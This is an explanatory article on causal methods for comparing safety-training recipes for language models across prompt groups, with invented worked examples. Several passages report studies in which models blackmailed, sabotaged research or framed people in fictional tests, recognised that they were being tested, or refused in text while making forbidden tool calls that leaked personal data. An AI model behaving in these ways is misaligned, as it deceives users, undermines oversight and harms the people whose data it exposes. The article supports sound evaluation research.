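# Estimating which safety-training recipes reduce failures on which kinds of prompt

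## The question, the terms and a running example

Safety training is the stage of a language model's development that makes it less likely to give harmful answers. The developer shows the model examples of good responses to risky requests, or scores the model's own responses and reinforces the better ones. The developer can vary the data, the scoring and the settings, so one starting model can lead to dozens of candidate versions. Working out which version fails less, and on which kinds of request, is a problem of cause and effect. Statisticians have studied the general form of this problem for decades, mostly in people.

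Candidate recipes have become easy to produce. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten kinds of failure, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Each method had about half an hour on one graphics processor to train a small model, and the winner for each failure was chosen from roughly 150 scored methods. A fix for one failure can make another worse, so when Chen and colleagues applied the approach to an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, they had the agent work on all ten failures together and rejected any method that significantly worsened one of them.

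### Why an average score does not settle the choice

The developer has to pick one of these procedures. When their average failure rates are close, choosing the one with the lowest average ignores most of what the developer could learn from the test.

In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained two models that differed only in their safety training. The first learned to comply or refuse according to the apparent intent of the request, and the second learned to be as helpful as it could within the safety policy, which might mean giving a general answer without the dangerous detail. On prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers judged 87% of the first model's answers safe and 90% of the second's. An automated grader also scored four responses from each model to every prompt in a broader set of about 9,000. The second model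 was safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on plainly benign and plainly malicious ones. It did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit activity, though the extra failures were probably milder.

An effect can change sign from one test set to another. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that, after further training on school mathematics problems, was much less harmful than its starting model on one safety benchmark and more harmful on another. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), which varies the intent behind a request while keeping the task the same, found models that looked safe on average but behaved inconsistently across versions of one task.

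Safety training, like training on mathematics problems, can reduce failures on some kinds of prompt and increase them on others. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) trained several open models first on example refusals and example answers to harmless requests, then on pairs of the models' own responses, one better and one worse. On Apertus-8B, harmful prompts in many languages succeeded 10.3% of the time before this training and 1.4% after it, while wrongful refusals of harmless prompts fell from 10.3% to 6.3%. On Olmo-3-7B, the same procedure cut successful attacks from 21.5% to 2.9% but raised wrongful refusals from 2.7% to 19.8%. The last figure may overstate the damage, because human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels. Still, a developer who measured only attacks would have missed the increase in wrongful refusals.

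### Terms

A *recipe* is a safety-training procedure, specified by its data, objective and settings, that a developer can run more than once. A *training run* is one execution of a recipe and produces one model. Two runs of the same recipe can differ in random seed or starting model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues found that a new seed in pretraining is enough to change which jailbreaks succeed (*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, 2026). An *arm*, a term from clinical trials, is one of the alternatives being compared, either the baseline or one of the K recipes.

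A *prompt group* is a set of prompts that share features known before any model answers, such as topic, language or type of attack. Failure can be far more common in one group than in another. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), the rate of unsafe responses without any attack was 1.56% for prompts about violent crimes and 20.31% for prompts about sexual content. A recipe can lower the first rate by at most 1.56 percentage points, so an average over topics mostly reflects changes in the topics with higher failure rates. Failure rates can differ as much by language. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo-3.1-32B gave no unsafe answers to the original English prompts of one benchmark but failed on 13.7% of the translated variants.

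The *failure rate* is the share of responses that a stated rule or judge marks as unsafe, or as wrongful refusals when those are the failure being studied. The judge is often another language model, as in the Apertus and Olmo measurements above.

### Potential outcomes and the group effect

The baseline is t_0 and the recipes are t_1 to t_K. For a given prompt, Y(t) is 1 if the response would fail under arm t and 0 if it would not. With ten arms, every prompt has ten of these *potential outcomes*, whether or not anybody collects them. *Estimation of causal effects with multiple treatments* (Lopez and Gutman, 2017) traces this framework to Jerzy Neyman, who proposed it for randomised experiments, and Donald Rubin, who extended it to data without randomisation. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models, where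 the "treatment" can be a mixture of training data or a choice of model, and the outcome can be a safety measure.

Let X stand for the prompt's features. The *group effect* of recipe k is

τ_k(x) = E[Y(t_k) − Y(t_0) | X = x]

For each prompt with features x, the formula subtracts the baseline's outcome from the recipe's, then averages the differences. It also averages over the randomness in the models' answers, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt each time. Because Y is either 0 or 1, the result is the recipe's failure rate on these prompts minus the baseline's, so a negative value means the recipe helps.

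Statisticians call this quantity the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE. *Comparison of meta-learners for estimating multi-valued treatment heterogeneous effects* (Acharki, Lugo and colleagues, 2022) defines it in this form for a baseline and K other treatments. Any two recipes can also be compared within a group by subtracting their effects, because the common baseline cancels. If one recipe has an effect of −10 points and another has −7 points in the same group, the first is 3 points better.

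In most fields that use this notation, researchers observe only one outcome per unit. A patient receives one treatment, and the result of the other stays unknown. Researchers usually call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, after Holland's *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986).

Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, give a radiotherapy example with synthetic data. Of 93 cancer patients who received proton therapy, 25% had trouble swallowing six months later. Nobody could observe the same patients after conventional photon therapy, so the researchers fitted a model to 750 earlier photon patients and used it to predict what the rate would have been with photon therapy. The model predicted 47%, which gives an estimated effect of −22 percentage points. Any error in the prediction carries over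 to that estimate.

Prompts are easier to work with than patients because a developer can send the same prompt to every model. But many deployed systems use a router, software that picks one model for each query, so their logs hold only one outcome per query, as with patients. Frauen and colleagues point out that if the router sends harder queries to the larger model, simply comparing averages can make the larger model look worse than it is.

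### The standard assumptions

Estimating group effects from one outcome per unit requires four assumptions. A developer who controls the evaluation can make some of them true by design.

*Unconfoundedness* means that, among prompts with the same recorded features, the choice of arm is unrelated to how the prompt would fare under any arm. A router violates this when it assigns prompts by difficulty, using information that isn't in the log. Random assignment guarantees unconfoundedness. Acharki and colleagues note that the assumption can't be tested, so without random assignment the analyst has to argue for it from knowledge of how the data arose.

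A prompt's *propensity* for an arm is the probability that a prompt with its features goes to that arm. *Overlap* means that every propensity is above zero, so every kind of prompt has some chance of going to every arm. If a router sends all Swahili prompts to one model, its log holds no evidence about how the other models handle Swahili.

*Consistency* means that the outcome recorded for a prompt is the potential outcome Y(t) of the arm that answered it. Y(t) is well defined only if the arm's label refers to a single version of the treatment. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives breastfeeding as an example of a label that covers several. Some mothers who start will stop within three months, and some will supplement with other milk, so "started breastfeeding" does not specify one treatment whose effect on an infant's weight anyone could estimate. Grouping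 nine different recipes as "safety-trained" creates the same problem. Acharki and colleagues warn against collapsing many treatments into a yes or a no in this way.

*Independence of units* means that one prompt's outcome does not depend on which arms the other prompts went to. Vaccine trials are an exception, since a vaccinated person also protects unvaccinated neighbours. A model that carried memories from one test prompt to the next would be another. Lopez and Gutman, as is common, combine this condition with the ban on hidden versions and call the two together the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). Formulas for statistical uncertainty usually also require the units to be separate draws from a population, and ten paraphrases of one prompt do not meet that requirement.

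### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up, to keep the arithmetic easy. A developer has a baseline model and nine recipes, which makes ten arms, with one model standing for each. The test set has 2,000 prompts in five groups of 400:

- direct harmful requests in English
- direct harmful requests in other languages
- harmful requests inside a role-play
- harmful requests hidden in code or a data format
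- dual-use questions

In all five groups, a failure is an unsafe answer. The example uses the role-play group, where the baseline fails on 20% of prompts and a typical good recipe fails on 10%, so the recipe's group effect is −10 percentage points. If the same recipe raised the failure rate by 10 points in one other group and changed nothing in the remaining three, its average failure rate over all 2,000 prompts would equal the baseline's. A ranking by average score would not show either change.

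The developer can collect the data in two ways. In a *full grid*, every model answers every prompt once, which takes 20,000 responses. Under *sparse assignment*, only one or a few of the models answer each prompt. In the version used here, the developer randomly splits the 400 prompts in each group evenly among the ten arms, 40 to each. Every prompt then has a propensity of one in ten for every arm, and the developer needs only 2,000 responses.

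| | Full grid | Sparse assignment |
|---|---|---|
| Responses in total | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Responses per arm in each group | 400 | 40 |
| Baseline failures to expect in the role-play group | 80 | 8 |
| Good recipe's failures to expect in the role-play group | 40 | 4 |
| Prompts on which both arms have an outcome | all | none |

Researchers usually accept the sparse design because it costs less, especially when people do the grading. Yuan and colleagues had three to five reviewers look at each comparison. With three reviewers per response, the full grid would need 60,000 judgments and the sparse design 6,000. But the sparse design leaves much less data to compare, with eight failures against four, on different prompts.

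The full grid also shows whether a recipe repaired a failure of the baseline, introduced a new failure or left the outcome unchanged on each prompt. No sparse design with one answer per prompt can show this. If failures drop from 80 to 40, the recipe could have repaired 40 prompts and broken none, or repaired all 80 and broken 40 others. The group effect is −10 points in both cases. To tell them apart, a developer needs to see both outcomes on the same prompts, and still has to allow for the chance that a model would answer differently on a second try.

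Sparse data leave nine of every ten potential outcomes unseen. One way to work around this is to use a *meta-learner*, a procedure that turns any ordinary prediction method, such as linear regression or a random forest, into an estimator of treatment effects that vary with features. In *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2019) set out a common framework for two arms and tried it on field experiments, including one that measured how a mailing affected voter turnout. Acharki and colleagues extended the framework to many arms and found that the most direct extensions of the two-arm methods do not always give satisfactory results.

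## Which causal assumptions hold in a controlled evaluation

A developer who runs an evaluation can pick the prompts, send them to any model and grade every answer by the same rule, so some of the standard causal assumptions hold by design. Others fail, often because the developer applies a recipe to a whole model but measures failures on individual prompts.

| Assumption | Full grid | Logs | What to do |
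|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfoundedness | Holds by design | Doubtful if a router or user chose the model | Randomise, or record what the router used |
| Overlap | Holds by design | Fails where some prompts never reach an arm | Collect new answers or drop those groups |
| Only one outcome seen per prompt | False | True | Compare arms on the same prompts where possible |
| One version behind each label | Usually fails | Usually fails, often with no record of the version | Fix the settings, repeat the training runs |
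| No interference between prompts | Holds if every prompt starts a new conversation | Can fail where a model has memory | Reset between prompts |
| Prompts are separate draws | Fails for shared templates | Fails for repeat users | Count templates or users as the units |
| Gaussian noise, constant variance | False | False | Use p(1 − p) |

### What the design settles

In a full grid, every prompt is run in every arm, so no assignment step could put more of the hard prompts in one arm. Every propensity, meaning a prompt's probability of being run in a given arm, equals one.

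Propensity weighting therefore has nothing to correct. The method divides each recorded outcome by the probability that such a prompt would be assigned to the arm that answered it, so outcomes from rare pairings count for more. When that probability is one, the weighted estimate is the difference between two failure rates. Random sparse assignment with equal shares gives the same result. In the role-play group of the invented example, the good recipe's model fails on 4 of its 40 prompts. Multiplying those 4 failures by ten and dividing by all 400 prompts gives 10%, the same as dividing 4 by 40.

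A full grid records each unit's outcome under every treatment, so the fundamental problem of causal inference, that only one outcome per unit can be observed, does not arise. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) calls such data "full-feedback".

A weaker form of the problem remains when the grid records only one answer per model. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) asked models the same harmful questions repeatedly. The average rate of flipping between refusal and compliance was 7.8% at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness in word choice, and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. A single answer put 7.6% of prompts in the wrong category. These flips mostly average out over hundreds of prompts, so a group's failure rate is still a fair estimate. Showing that a recipe fixed the failure on one particular prompt requires several answers from each model.

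Some scores in a fully planned grid can also be missing. An audit in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found 112 missing score files for one benchmark of harmful requests and 109 for each of two others. The researchers reported the affected averages only where all the required scores existed. If a disk error destroyed the files at random, the loss only makes the sample smaller. But if the grading software crashes on long answers, and long answers are more often unsafe, the remaining scores would make whichever model writes the longest unsafe answers look safer than it is. Counting missing scores by arm and prompt group is a simple way to check for this.

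### One recipe, one training run

In a drug trial, researchers give a patient the drug and measure that same patient's health. In an evaluation, the developer applies the recipe to a starting model but then measures failures on prompts. Giving all ten models the same prompts makes the comparison between models fair, but how much we can learn about the recipes depends on how many models each recipe has produced.

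*Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) illustrates the same structure with surgery. If any of three surgeons of unequal skill might perform an operation, a patient has no single potential outcome under "surgery". The outcome is therefore written as Y(a, k), where a is the treatment and k is the version, here the surgeon. For safety training, a is the recipe and k is the training run.

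This notation separates two effects. One compares a particular version of a treatment with a particular version of another:

E[Y(a, k)] − E[Y(a*, k*)]

The other approach is to let the versions of a treatment occur as they normally would and average over them. VanderWeele and Hernan argue that a health system choosing between surgery and radiation needs this average, because the best surgeon cannot operate on every patient.

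Unlike a hospital, a developer can use one good training run to serve every user. If the developer is about to release one of the ten models, only that model's effect matters, and the prompts alone are enough to estimate it. If the developer plans to run the recipe again on next year's starting model, the average effect over runs matters, and the sample size is the number of runs. With one run per recipe, the sample size is one, regardless of how many prompts the test has.

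Published comparisons often include more runs of one method than of another. *HARC* (2026) proposes a new safety-training method and trains it with three random seeds, but trains each competing method with only one. The repeats show that the new method's results are stable, but not whether a competitor had an unlucky run.

### Other versions behind the same label

Besides the training run, a recipe's name leaves open the checkpoint (the point in training at which the developer saved the model), the system prompt and the sampling settings, which can all change the failure rate. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues found in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research much more often in a fictional test scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Even at temperature zero, identical calls can return different outputs (*How Reproducible Are Evaluation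 Conclusions?*, 2026).

Such differences bias the comparison most when they coincide with the arms. If a developer tests the new recipe's model with a new system prompt and reuses last month's baseline scores, the measured effect combines the effects of the recipe and the system prompt. Randomising the test prompts doesn't separate them. VanderWeele and Hernan stress that the assumption of a single treatment version matters in randomised trials too, although researchers often state it only when they analyse observational data. They also note that differences between versions can affect one outcome but not another. For example, a new system prompt might change how often a model refuses dual-use questions without changing how it responds to direct harmful requests.

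A related difficulty is the *compound treatment*, which changes several things at once. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, demonstrate it with edited prompts. A model changed its answers to medical exam questions 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable. Swapping the gender had also changed the wording, which could account for most of the changed answers, so the 14.9% rate alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

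A recipe can also change several things at once. One that adds safety data usually adds training steps too, and any extra training might shift refusals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared a model given a safety corpus in the last stretch of pretraining with a model given ordinary web text. The safety corpus had 219 million tokens (word fragments), so the researchers repeated it to fill a budget of 500 million. The two models therefore differed in both content and repetition. To separate these effects, the researchers trained a third model on a single pass of the corpus and put it through the same later training with three seeds. On one set of unsafe prompts, where a lower score means that the model lost less of its safety, the web-text model scored 51.2, the repeated-corpus model 35.7 and the single-pass model 35.3. Repetition explains almost none of the benefit on that test.

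A developer can also test a recipe's steps by removing them one at a time. Kutasov and colleagues built a training set of conversations in which a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma. The model trained on it misbehaved in about 1% of test scenarios. Without the step in which Claude rewrote the final responses to fit Anthropic's written principles, the rate was 19%. Without the step that polished the users' questions, it was 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full recipe's rate. A developer needs this breakdown to reuse one step in another recipe, but not to adopt the whole recipe, since then only the combined effect matters.

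Yang and colleagues take several ways to handle multiple versions of a treatment from the causal literature, and all of them apply to controlled evaluations. The developer can specify the treatment more narrowly, for instance by using one system prompt and one temperature for every arm, or vary the version deliberately and check whether the effect stays the same. If it doesn't, an average over versions can still be meaningful, provided the developer states which versions it includes and in what proportions.

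### Prompts that share a template

If every prompt starts a new conversation, sending one prompt to a model cannot affect its answer to another, so there is no interference between prompts. This doesn't guarantee that the prompts provide independent evidence.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison (2025) quotes, describes a test suite of "many similar variants of three core scenarios". Such a suite can provide little evidence about a fourth scenario, even if it contains thousands of prompts.

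The loss can be large. Suppose the 400 role-play prompts in the invented example come from 20 templates, each filled in 20 ways, and that outcomes within a template have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the estimated failure rate then grows by a factor of

1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7

so the 400 prompts carry about as much information as 60 unrelated ones. For the baseline's failure rate of 20%, the standard error rises from 2.0 to 5.2 percentage points. Writing more variants of the same 20 templates would barely reduce it, while new templates would. The developer should therefore record each prompt's template or source before the test.

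### Outcomes that are zero or one

Acharki and colleagues derived their upper bounds on the error of each meta-learner under a specific model of noise. They assume that

Y(t) = f(t, X) + ε(t)

where f is the average outcome for prompts with features X under arm t, and ε(t) is Gaussian noise with the same variance σ² in every arm and for every X. Acharki and colleagues had continuous outcomes in mind, such as the heat output of a geothermal well.

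Each outcome is recorded as 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, so its variance depends on the probability of failure, p, and equals p(1 − p). In the role-play group, the baseline fails 20% of the time and the good recipe 10%, so the baseline's variance is nearly twice as large (0.16 against 0.09). The difference can be larger between topics, and the two MLCommons topics with failure rates of 1.56% and 20.31% have variances that differ by a factor of about ten.

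The meta-learners themselves still work on such data, because the argument that they recover the group effect on average doesn't need Gaussian noise. What a developer shouldn't do is read the published bounds as error estimates for failure rates. One of those bounds, for the method that fits a separate outcome model to each arm, grows with

1/ρ(t_k) + 1/ρ(t_0)

where ρ(t) is the share of the data that arm t receives. For a simple difference between two failure rates, each term needs its own variance on top: p_k(1 − p_k) for the recipe and p_0(1 − p_0) for the baseline. In the sparse design, with 40 role-play prompts per arm, the standard error of the difference comes to

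√(0.09/40 + 0.16/40) ≈ 0.079

or 7.9 percentage points, for an effect of −10.

The standard error formula can mislead when failures are rare. If a model fails on none of 400 prompts, putting p = 0 into the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the failure rate were known to be exactly zero. If the prompts are independent, a true failure rate of up to about 0.75% is still compatible with that result at the usual 95% level.

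### Test prompts that resemble one recipe's training data

A comparison can be unfair even when every arm answers the same prompts, because one recipe's training data may have contained some of them. Researchers often draw on public collections of harmful requests to build both recipes and benchmarks.

The overlap between training data and test prompts can differ greatly from one test set to the next. *Similar Models Learn Differently* reports that its safety corpus shared 2 of 520 prompts with AdvBench, 3 of 200 with the unsafe half of XSTest, and 196 of 1,000 with BeaverTails, 185 of them word for word. The shared BeaverTails prompts were removed before results were reported. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open training procedure, uses a rule of thumb that a training set is contaminated if it overlaps with more than 2% of the prompts in any evaluation. The safety corpus would break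 that rule, but only on BeaverTails.

Memorised prompts can make a useless recipe look helpful. Suppose that 80 of the 400 role-play prompts appear in a recipe's training data. The recipe's model never fails on those 80 but fails on 20% of the other 320, and the baseline fails 20% of the time on both sets. The recipe's overall failure rate is 64 out of 400, or 16%, so the developer measures an effect of −4 points that would not appear on new prompts. Splitting the group reveals the problem, because the effect is −20 points on the shared prompts and zero on the rest. The inflation can be larger than 4 points on tests of reasoning ability. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model whose training data included three copies of six benchmarks scored an average of 10.8 points higher on them than a model trained on clean data.

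Removing exact copies may not be enough, because a recipe can still train on the same kind of scenario as the test. The HARC researchers found no exact test prompts in the data for one of the methods they compared against, but they did find shared topics. Kutasov and colleagues studied the effect of such similarity using a test that places a model in fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They generated thousands of scenarios with a similar structure and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that resisted the temptation. The rate of misbehaviour fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the responses also explained the ethical reasons, and to about 1% with a larger set of these responses.

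However, training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. A training set of ethical advice, which looked quite unlike the test, improved test results just as much with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the model trained on it also did better on the audits. Kutasov and colleagues see the same pattern in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models in situations far from those scenarios. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the released models differ in many other ways.

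Evaluators should check whether a recipe has a large effect on prompts that resemble its training data and a small one elsewhere. This pattern isn't always a fault. Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly against a narrow problem, such as one specific jailbreak. The developer then has evidence about that jailbreak and should not describe it as evidence about safety in general.

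### Testers who adapt to the model

Many safety tests have no fixed list of prompts. In *red teaming*, testers attack a model and base each new prompt on its earlier answers. This finds failures that a fixed list would miss, but makes the resulting attack success rates hard to compare. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many conclusions about which system is safer rest on rates that measure different things or measure them badly. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) summarises the paper as finding that the conditions for a valid comparison are rarely met.

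Two models' measured failure rates can differ because testers made more attempts on one than on the other. Suppose each attempt to make either model fail has an independent 10% chance of success. If testers make one attempt per request on the first model and up to ten on the second, they will succeed on 10% of requests with the first and about 65% with the second.

Testing new recipes on saved attacks can exaggerate their benefit, because the attacks were saved for having worked on the baseline. Suppose testers try 400 prompts on the baseline, each with a 20% chance of producing a failure on any attempt, and keep the 80 that worked. The baseline's recorded failure rate on those 80 is 100%, but an exact copy of it would fail on only about 16 of them and so appear 80 percentage points safer. The distortion is usually smaller with real prompts, because some of them work nearly every time. Testers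 can check for it by running the baseline again on the saved prompts. If its failure rate drops well below 100%, the size of the drop is the part of any recipe's apparent benefit that comes from selection.

Even after a rerun, the list contains only prompts that suit the baseline's weaknesses. A recipe that fixed those weaknesses but introduced new ones would still score well on it. For a fair comparison, the developer can freeze a list of prompts written without seeing any arm's answers, or apply the same attack procedure to every arm with the same number of attempts. If the procedure is adaptive, the unit is the whole attack, and the outcome is whether the attacker succeeds within the allowed attempts.

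### Tests that differ from deployment

Randomisation makes a comparison fair for the prompts in the test, but those prompts may still differ from the ones users will send. The same problem arises in medicine, where trials of beta-blockers, a type of heart drug, have reached different conclusions in different settings. *When randomization is not enough* attributes the differing results to the conditions in which the drug is used, which randomisation within a trial cannot equalise across populations and health systems.

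Of the ways deployment can differ from the test, a different mix of prompts is the easiest to correct for. The invented recipe lowers the failure rate by 10 points on role-play and raises it by 10 points on one other group, say dual-use questions, and these effects cancel in the test. If deployment traffic were 2% role-play and 30% dual-use questions, the recipe would raise the overall failure rate by 2.8 points. The developer can calculate this from the group effects and the traffic shares without a new test.

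Reweighting test results can't show how a recipe performs on a kind of prompt that the test left out. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models, nearly all of the harmlessness training was chat without tools. According to Kutasov and colleagues, this had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat, but it did not prepare the Claude 4 models for tasks that involve using software tools. A test made up only of chat prompts would have missed the problem. Adding tool definitions to the training conversations, even though the requests didn't need tools, substantially reduced misbehaviour in tool-using scenarios.

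Benchmarks with the same stated purpose can also give conflicting results. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that on XSTest, Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of safe prompts and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.44%, but that a model that does well on one such benchmark may refuse far too much on another. If a recipe's effect on a prompt group appears on one benchmark but not on another, the developer has reason to doubt that it will appear in deployment.

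A harder problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* explains that consistency requires, among other things, that taking part in a study affect outcomes only through the treatment. In medicine, a change in people's behaviour because researchers are watching them is called a Hawthorne effect. Anthropic withheld the full results of its blackmail, murder and framing scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often wrote that it was being tested, and the company did not trust the results to represent behaviour in real situations. Fortune (2025) reported similar behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its May 2026 assessment of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic again noted "some concerning hints related to evaluation awareness".

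A comparison of recipes can mislead if models in different arms differ in how often they recognise a test. A recipe that trains on artificial test scenarios might teach a model to spot them, and its measured effect would then combine safer behaviour with better detection of tests. Signs of this include remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning and an effect that shrinks as the developer makes the scenarios more realistic. The absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that the model did not recognise the tests, since the Haiku 4.5 system card assumes that the model also recognised tests without mentioning it in its reasoning.

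### When the data come from logs

Developers need observational methods when they can't, or didn't, send the same prompts to every arm. This is usually because the data come from production logs. Frauen and colleagues base much of their argument for causal methods on such logs, and they use a router example to show why the methods are needed.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a large model fails less often than a small one on both easy queries (4% versus 5%) and hard ones (20% versus 30%). Out of 1,000 easy and 1,000 hard queries, the router sends 100 of the easy ones and 900 of the hard ones to the large model, and the rest to the small one.

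| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on easy queries | 4 of 100 | 45 of 900 |
| Failures on hard queries | 180 of 900 | 30 of 100 |
| Failure rate in the log | 18.4% | 7.5% |
| Failure rate if it answered all 2,000 | 12.0% | 17.5% |

In the log, the better model appears to fail more than twice as often as the other. Propensity weighting corrects this. The large model's 180 failures on hard queries, divided by their propensity of 0.9, become 200, and its 4 failures on easy queries, divided by 0.1, become 40. The total is 240 out of 2,000, or 12%. The calculation works only because the analyst knows which queries were hard. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and the logged context contain enough information for such adjustments.

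The same problem arises whenever someone other than the analyst matched prompts with models. In a staged release, a company may give a new model to its own staff first, and staff ask different questions from the public. Giving the model to a random share of users instead would restore unconfoundedness. Public leaderboards often compare only the pairs of models that the site's rule selects. If developers submit scores only for benchmarks on which their models do well, whether a score is missing also depends on how well the model would have done.

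Adjustment can help in such data. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Prompts for Large Language Models*, used past records to predict which instructions would work best for a given query. Instructions that people had mostly tried on easy queries looked better than they were. To correct for this, the researchers used *double machine learning*, which predicts the outcome and the treatment from the query's features, then relates the errors of the two predictions. When they replaced this with an ordinary predictive model, their system performed substantially worse, especially on hard queries. Their tasks were mathematics and data analysis, so the result supports the method but doesn't measure its value for safety.

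Frauen and colleagues give several reasons why cause and effect are hard to establish in language-model development, including that an earlier policy chose the logged actions and that only some outputs received labels. A controlled grid with complete scores removes these two obstacles. Training a model on every possible mixture of data would still be too expensive, so they propose learning to predict the results of untried mixtures from those already tried. More prompts would not fill this gap, because the missing observations are training runs.

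An automated judge can bias results even in a full grid, where every recipe is tested on every prompt. If the judge systematically prefers long responses and no unbiased human labels exist, researchers cannot recover the true effect of a change from its scores. Grading more answers makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

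## Choosing the failure measure and the prompt groups

The developer first decides what to count as a failure. That decision can change which recipe looks better, and so can an automated judge's bias. A model that only writes text fails by writing something unsafe, but a model that can operate software may refuse a request in words and carry it out anyway.

### What the model says and what it does

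Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six models as assistants in six regulated fields, such as finance and law. Each model had simulated tools for looking up or exporting records, and the prompts tried to make it open records that it should have left alone. The researchers checked every tool call against rules that defined the forbidden ones. They also searched each final message for a refusal and for personal data planted in the records. One version of the system prompt urged the models to call tools before responding. Under that prompt, the ranking of GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast depended on the outcome:

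| Outcome | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Refused in text and disclosed no personal data | about 35% | about 23% |
| Made no forbidden tool call | 16% | 24% |
| Made a forbidden call and disclosed personal data | 54% | 55% |

GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 cases where it refused in text. A developer who counted refusals would prefer GPT-5.2, one who counted forbidden calls would prefer Grok, and one who counted disclosures would see no real difference. Some forbidden calls may be less serious than others, since a model could query the records and then decline to pass them on. In a real deployment, though, the query would already have reached the database.

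These were finished models rather than training recipes, but a recipe that trains only on written refusals could easily produce the same split. A developer whose model will use tools should therefore measure tool calls and record text refusals as a separate outcome.

### When the judge errs more on one recipe

Rules can check tool calls, but free text usually needs a judge. The judge's *sensitivity* is the share of true failures that it marks as failures. Its *specificity* is the share of acceptable responses that it passes, so one minus the specificity is its false-alarm rate. If the true failure rate is p, the judge will on average report

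observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Suppose recipes A and B both have a true failure rate of 20%, and the judge catches 90% of the failures of each. Its false-alarm rate is 5% on A's acceptable answers and 15% on B's, perhaps because B's model writes longer ones. The observed rates are

A: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 22%

B: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.80 = 30%

The gap of 8 points is entirely judge error.

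A judge with the same error rates on both arms cannot create a false difference between them, but it shrinks a real one. The observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, J is 0.85, and a true effect of −10 points appears as −8.5. If the false-alarm rate is 30% on answers in languages other than English, J is 0.6 there, and the same effect appears as −6. The developer might then conclude that the recipe works better in English, although only the judge's accuracy differs.

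Judge error is likely to vary between models. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) compared four safety judges with human labels on 6,642 responses. The judges' accuracy changed with the model that wrote the response, the attack and the topic, and on average it was little better than a coin flip. The sample was hard because it included only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so this average doesn't describe accuracy on ordinary test responses. Still, differences in judge accuracy between models could bias any comparison of recipes.

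False alarms also accumulate when a test allows repeated attempts. If an attack counts as successful whenever the judge flags any of 20 responses, and each safe response has an independent 5% chance of being flagged, a model that gives only safe responses would appear to fail 64% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues found that false alarms disproportionately inflate the measured success rates of attacks that sample many responses.

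A scorer can have high overall accuracy and still have this problem. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, studied an automatic scorer that checked whether models made unsupported claims about invented films, cities and scientists. The study's arms were six ways of prompting rather than training recipes, and another language model supplied the reference labels. The scorer's F1, an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.916. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another, although 48 responses per arm were too few to establish that the rates differed. On 300 matched cases, the gap between two of the prompts was 9.3 points according to the scorer and 2.3 points according to the reference labels.

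Chang and colleagues audited their judge by hand and found a much larger error. They took small models that another project had pretrained on 25 mixes of data, gave them all the same kind of safety training to produce 150 models, and measured how often each failed to refuse jailbreak prompts. The judge's labels gave a mean non-refusal rate of 0.528. Two of the researchers then labelled 400 responses without seeing the judge's labels. The judge had flagged 98% of the true non-refusals, but also about 37% of the other responses. Correcting for these false positives lowered the mean to 0.278 (95% interval 0.230 to 0.324).

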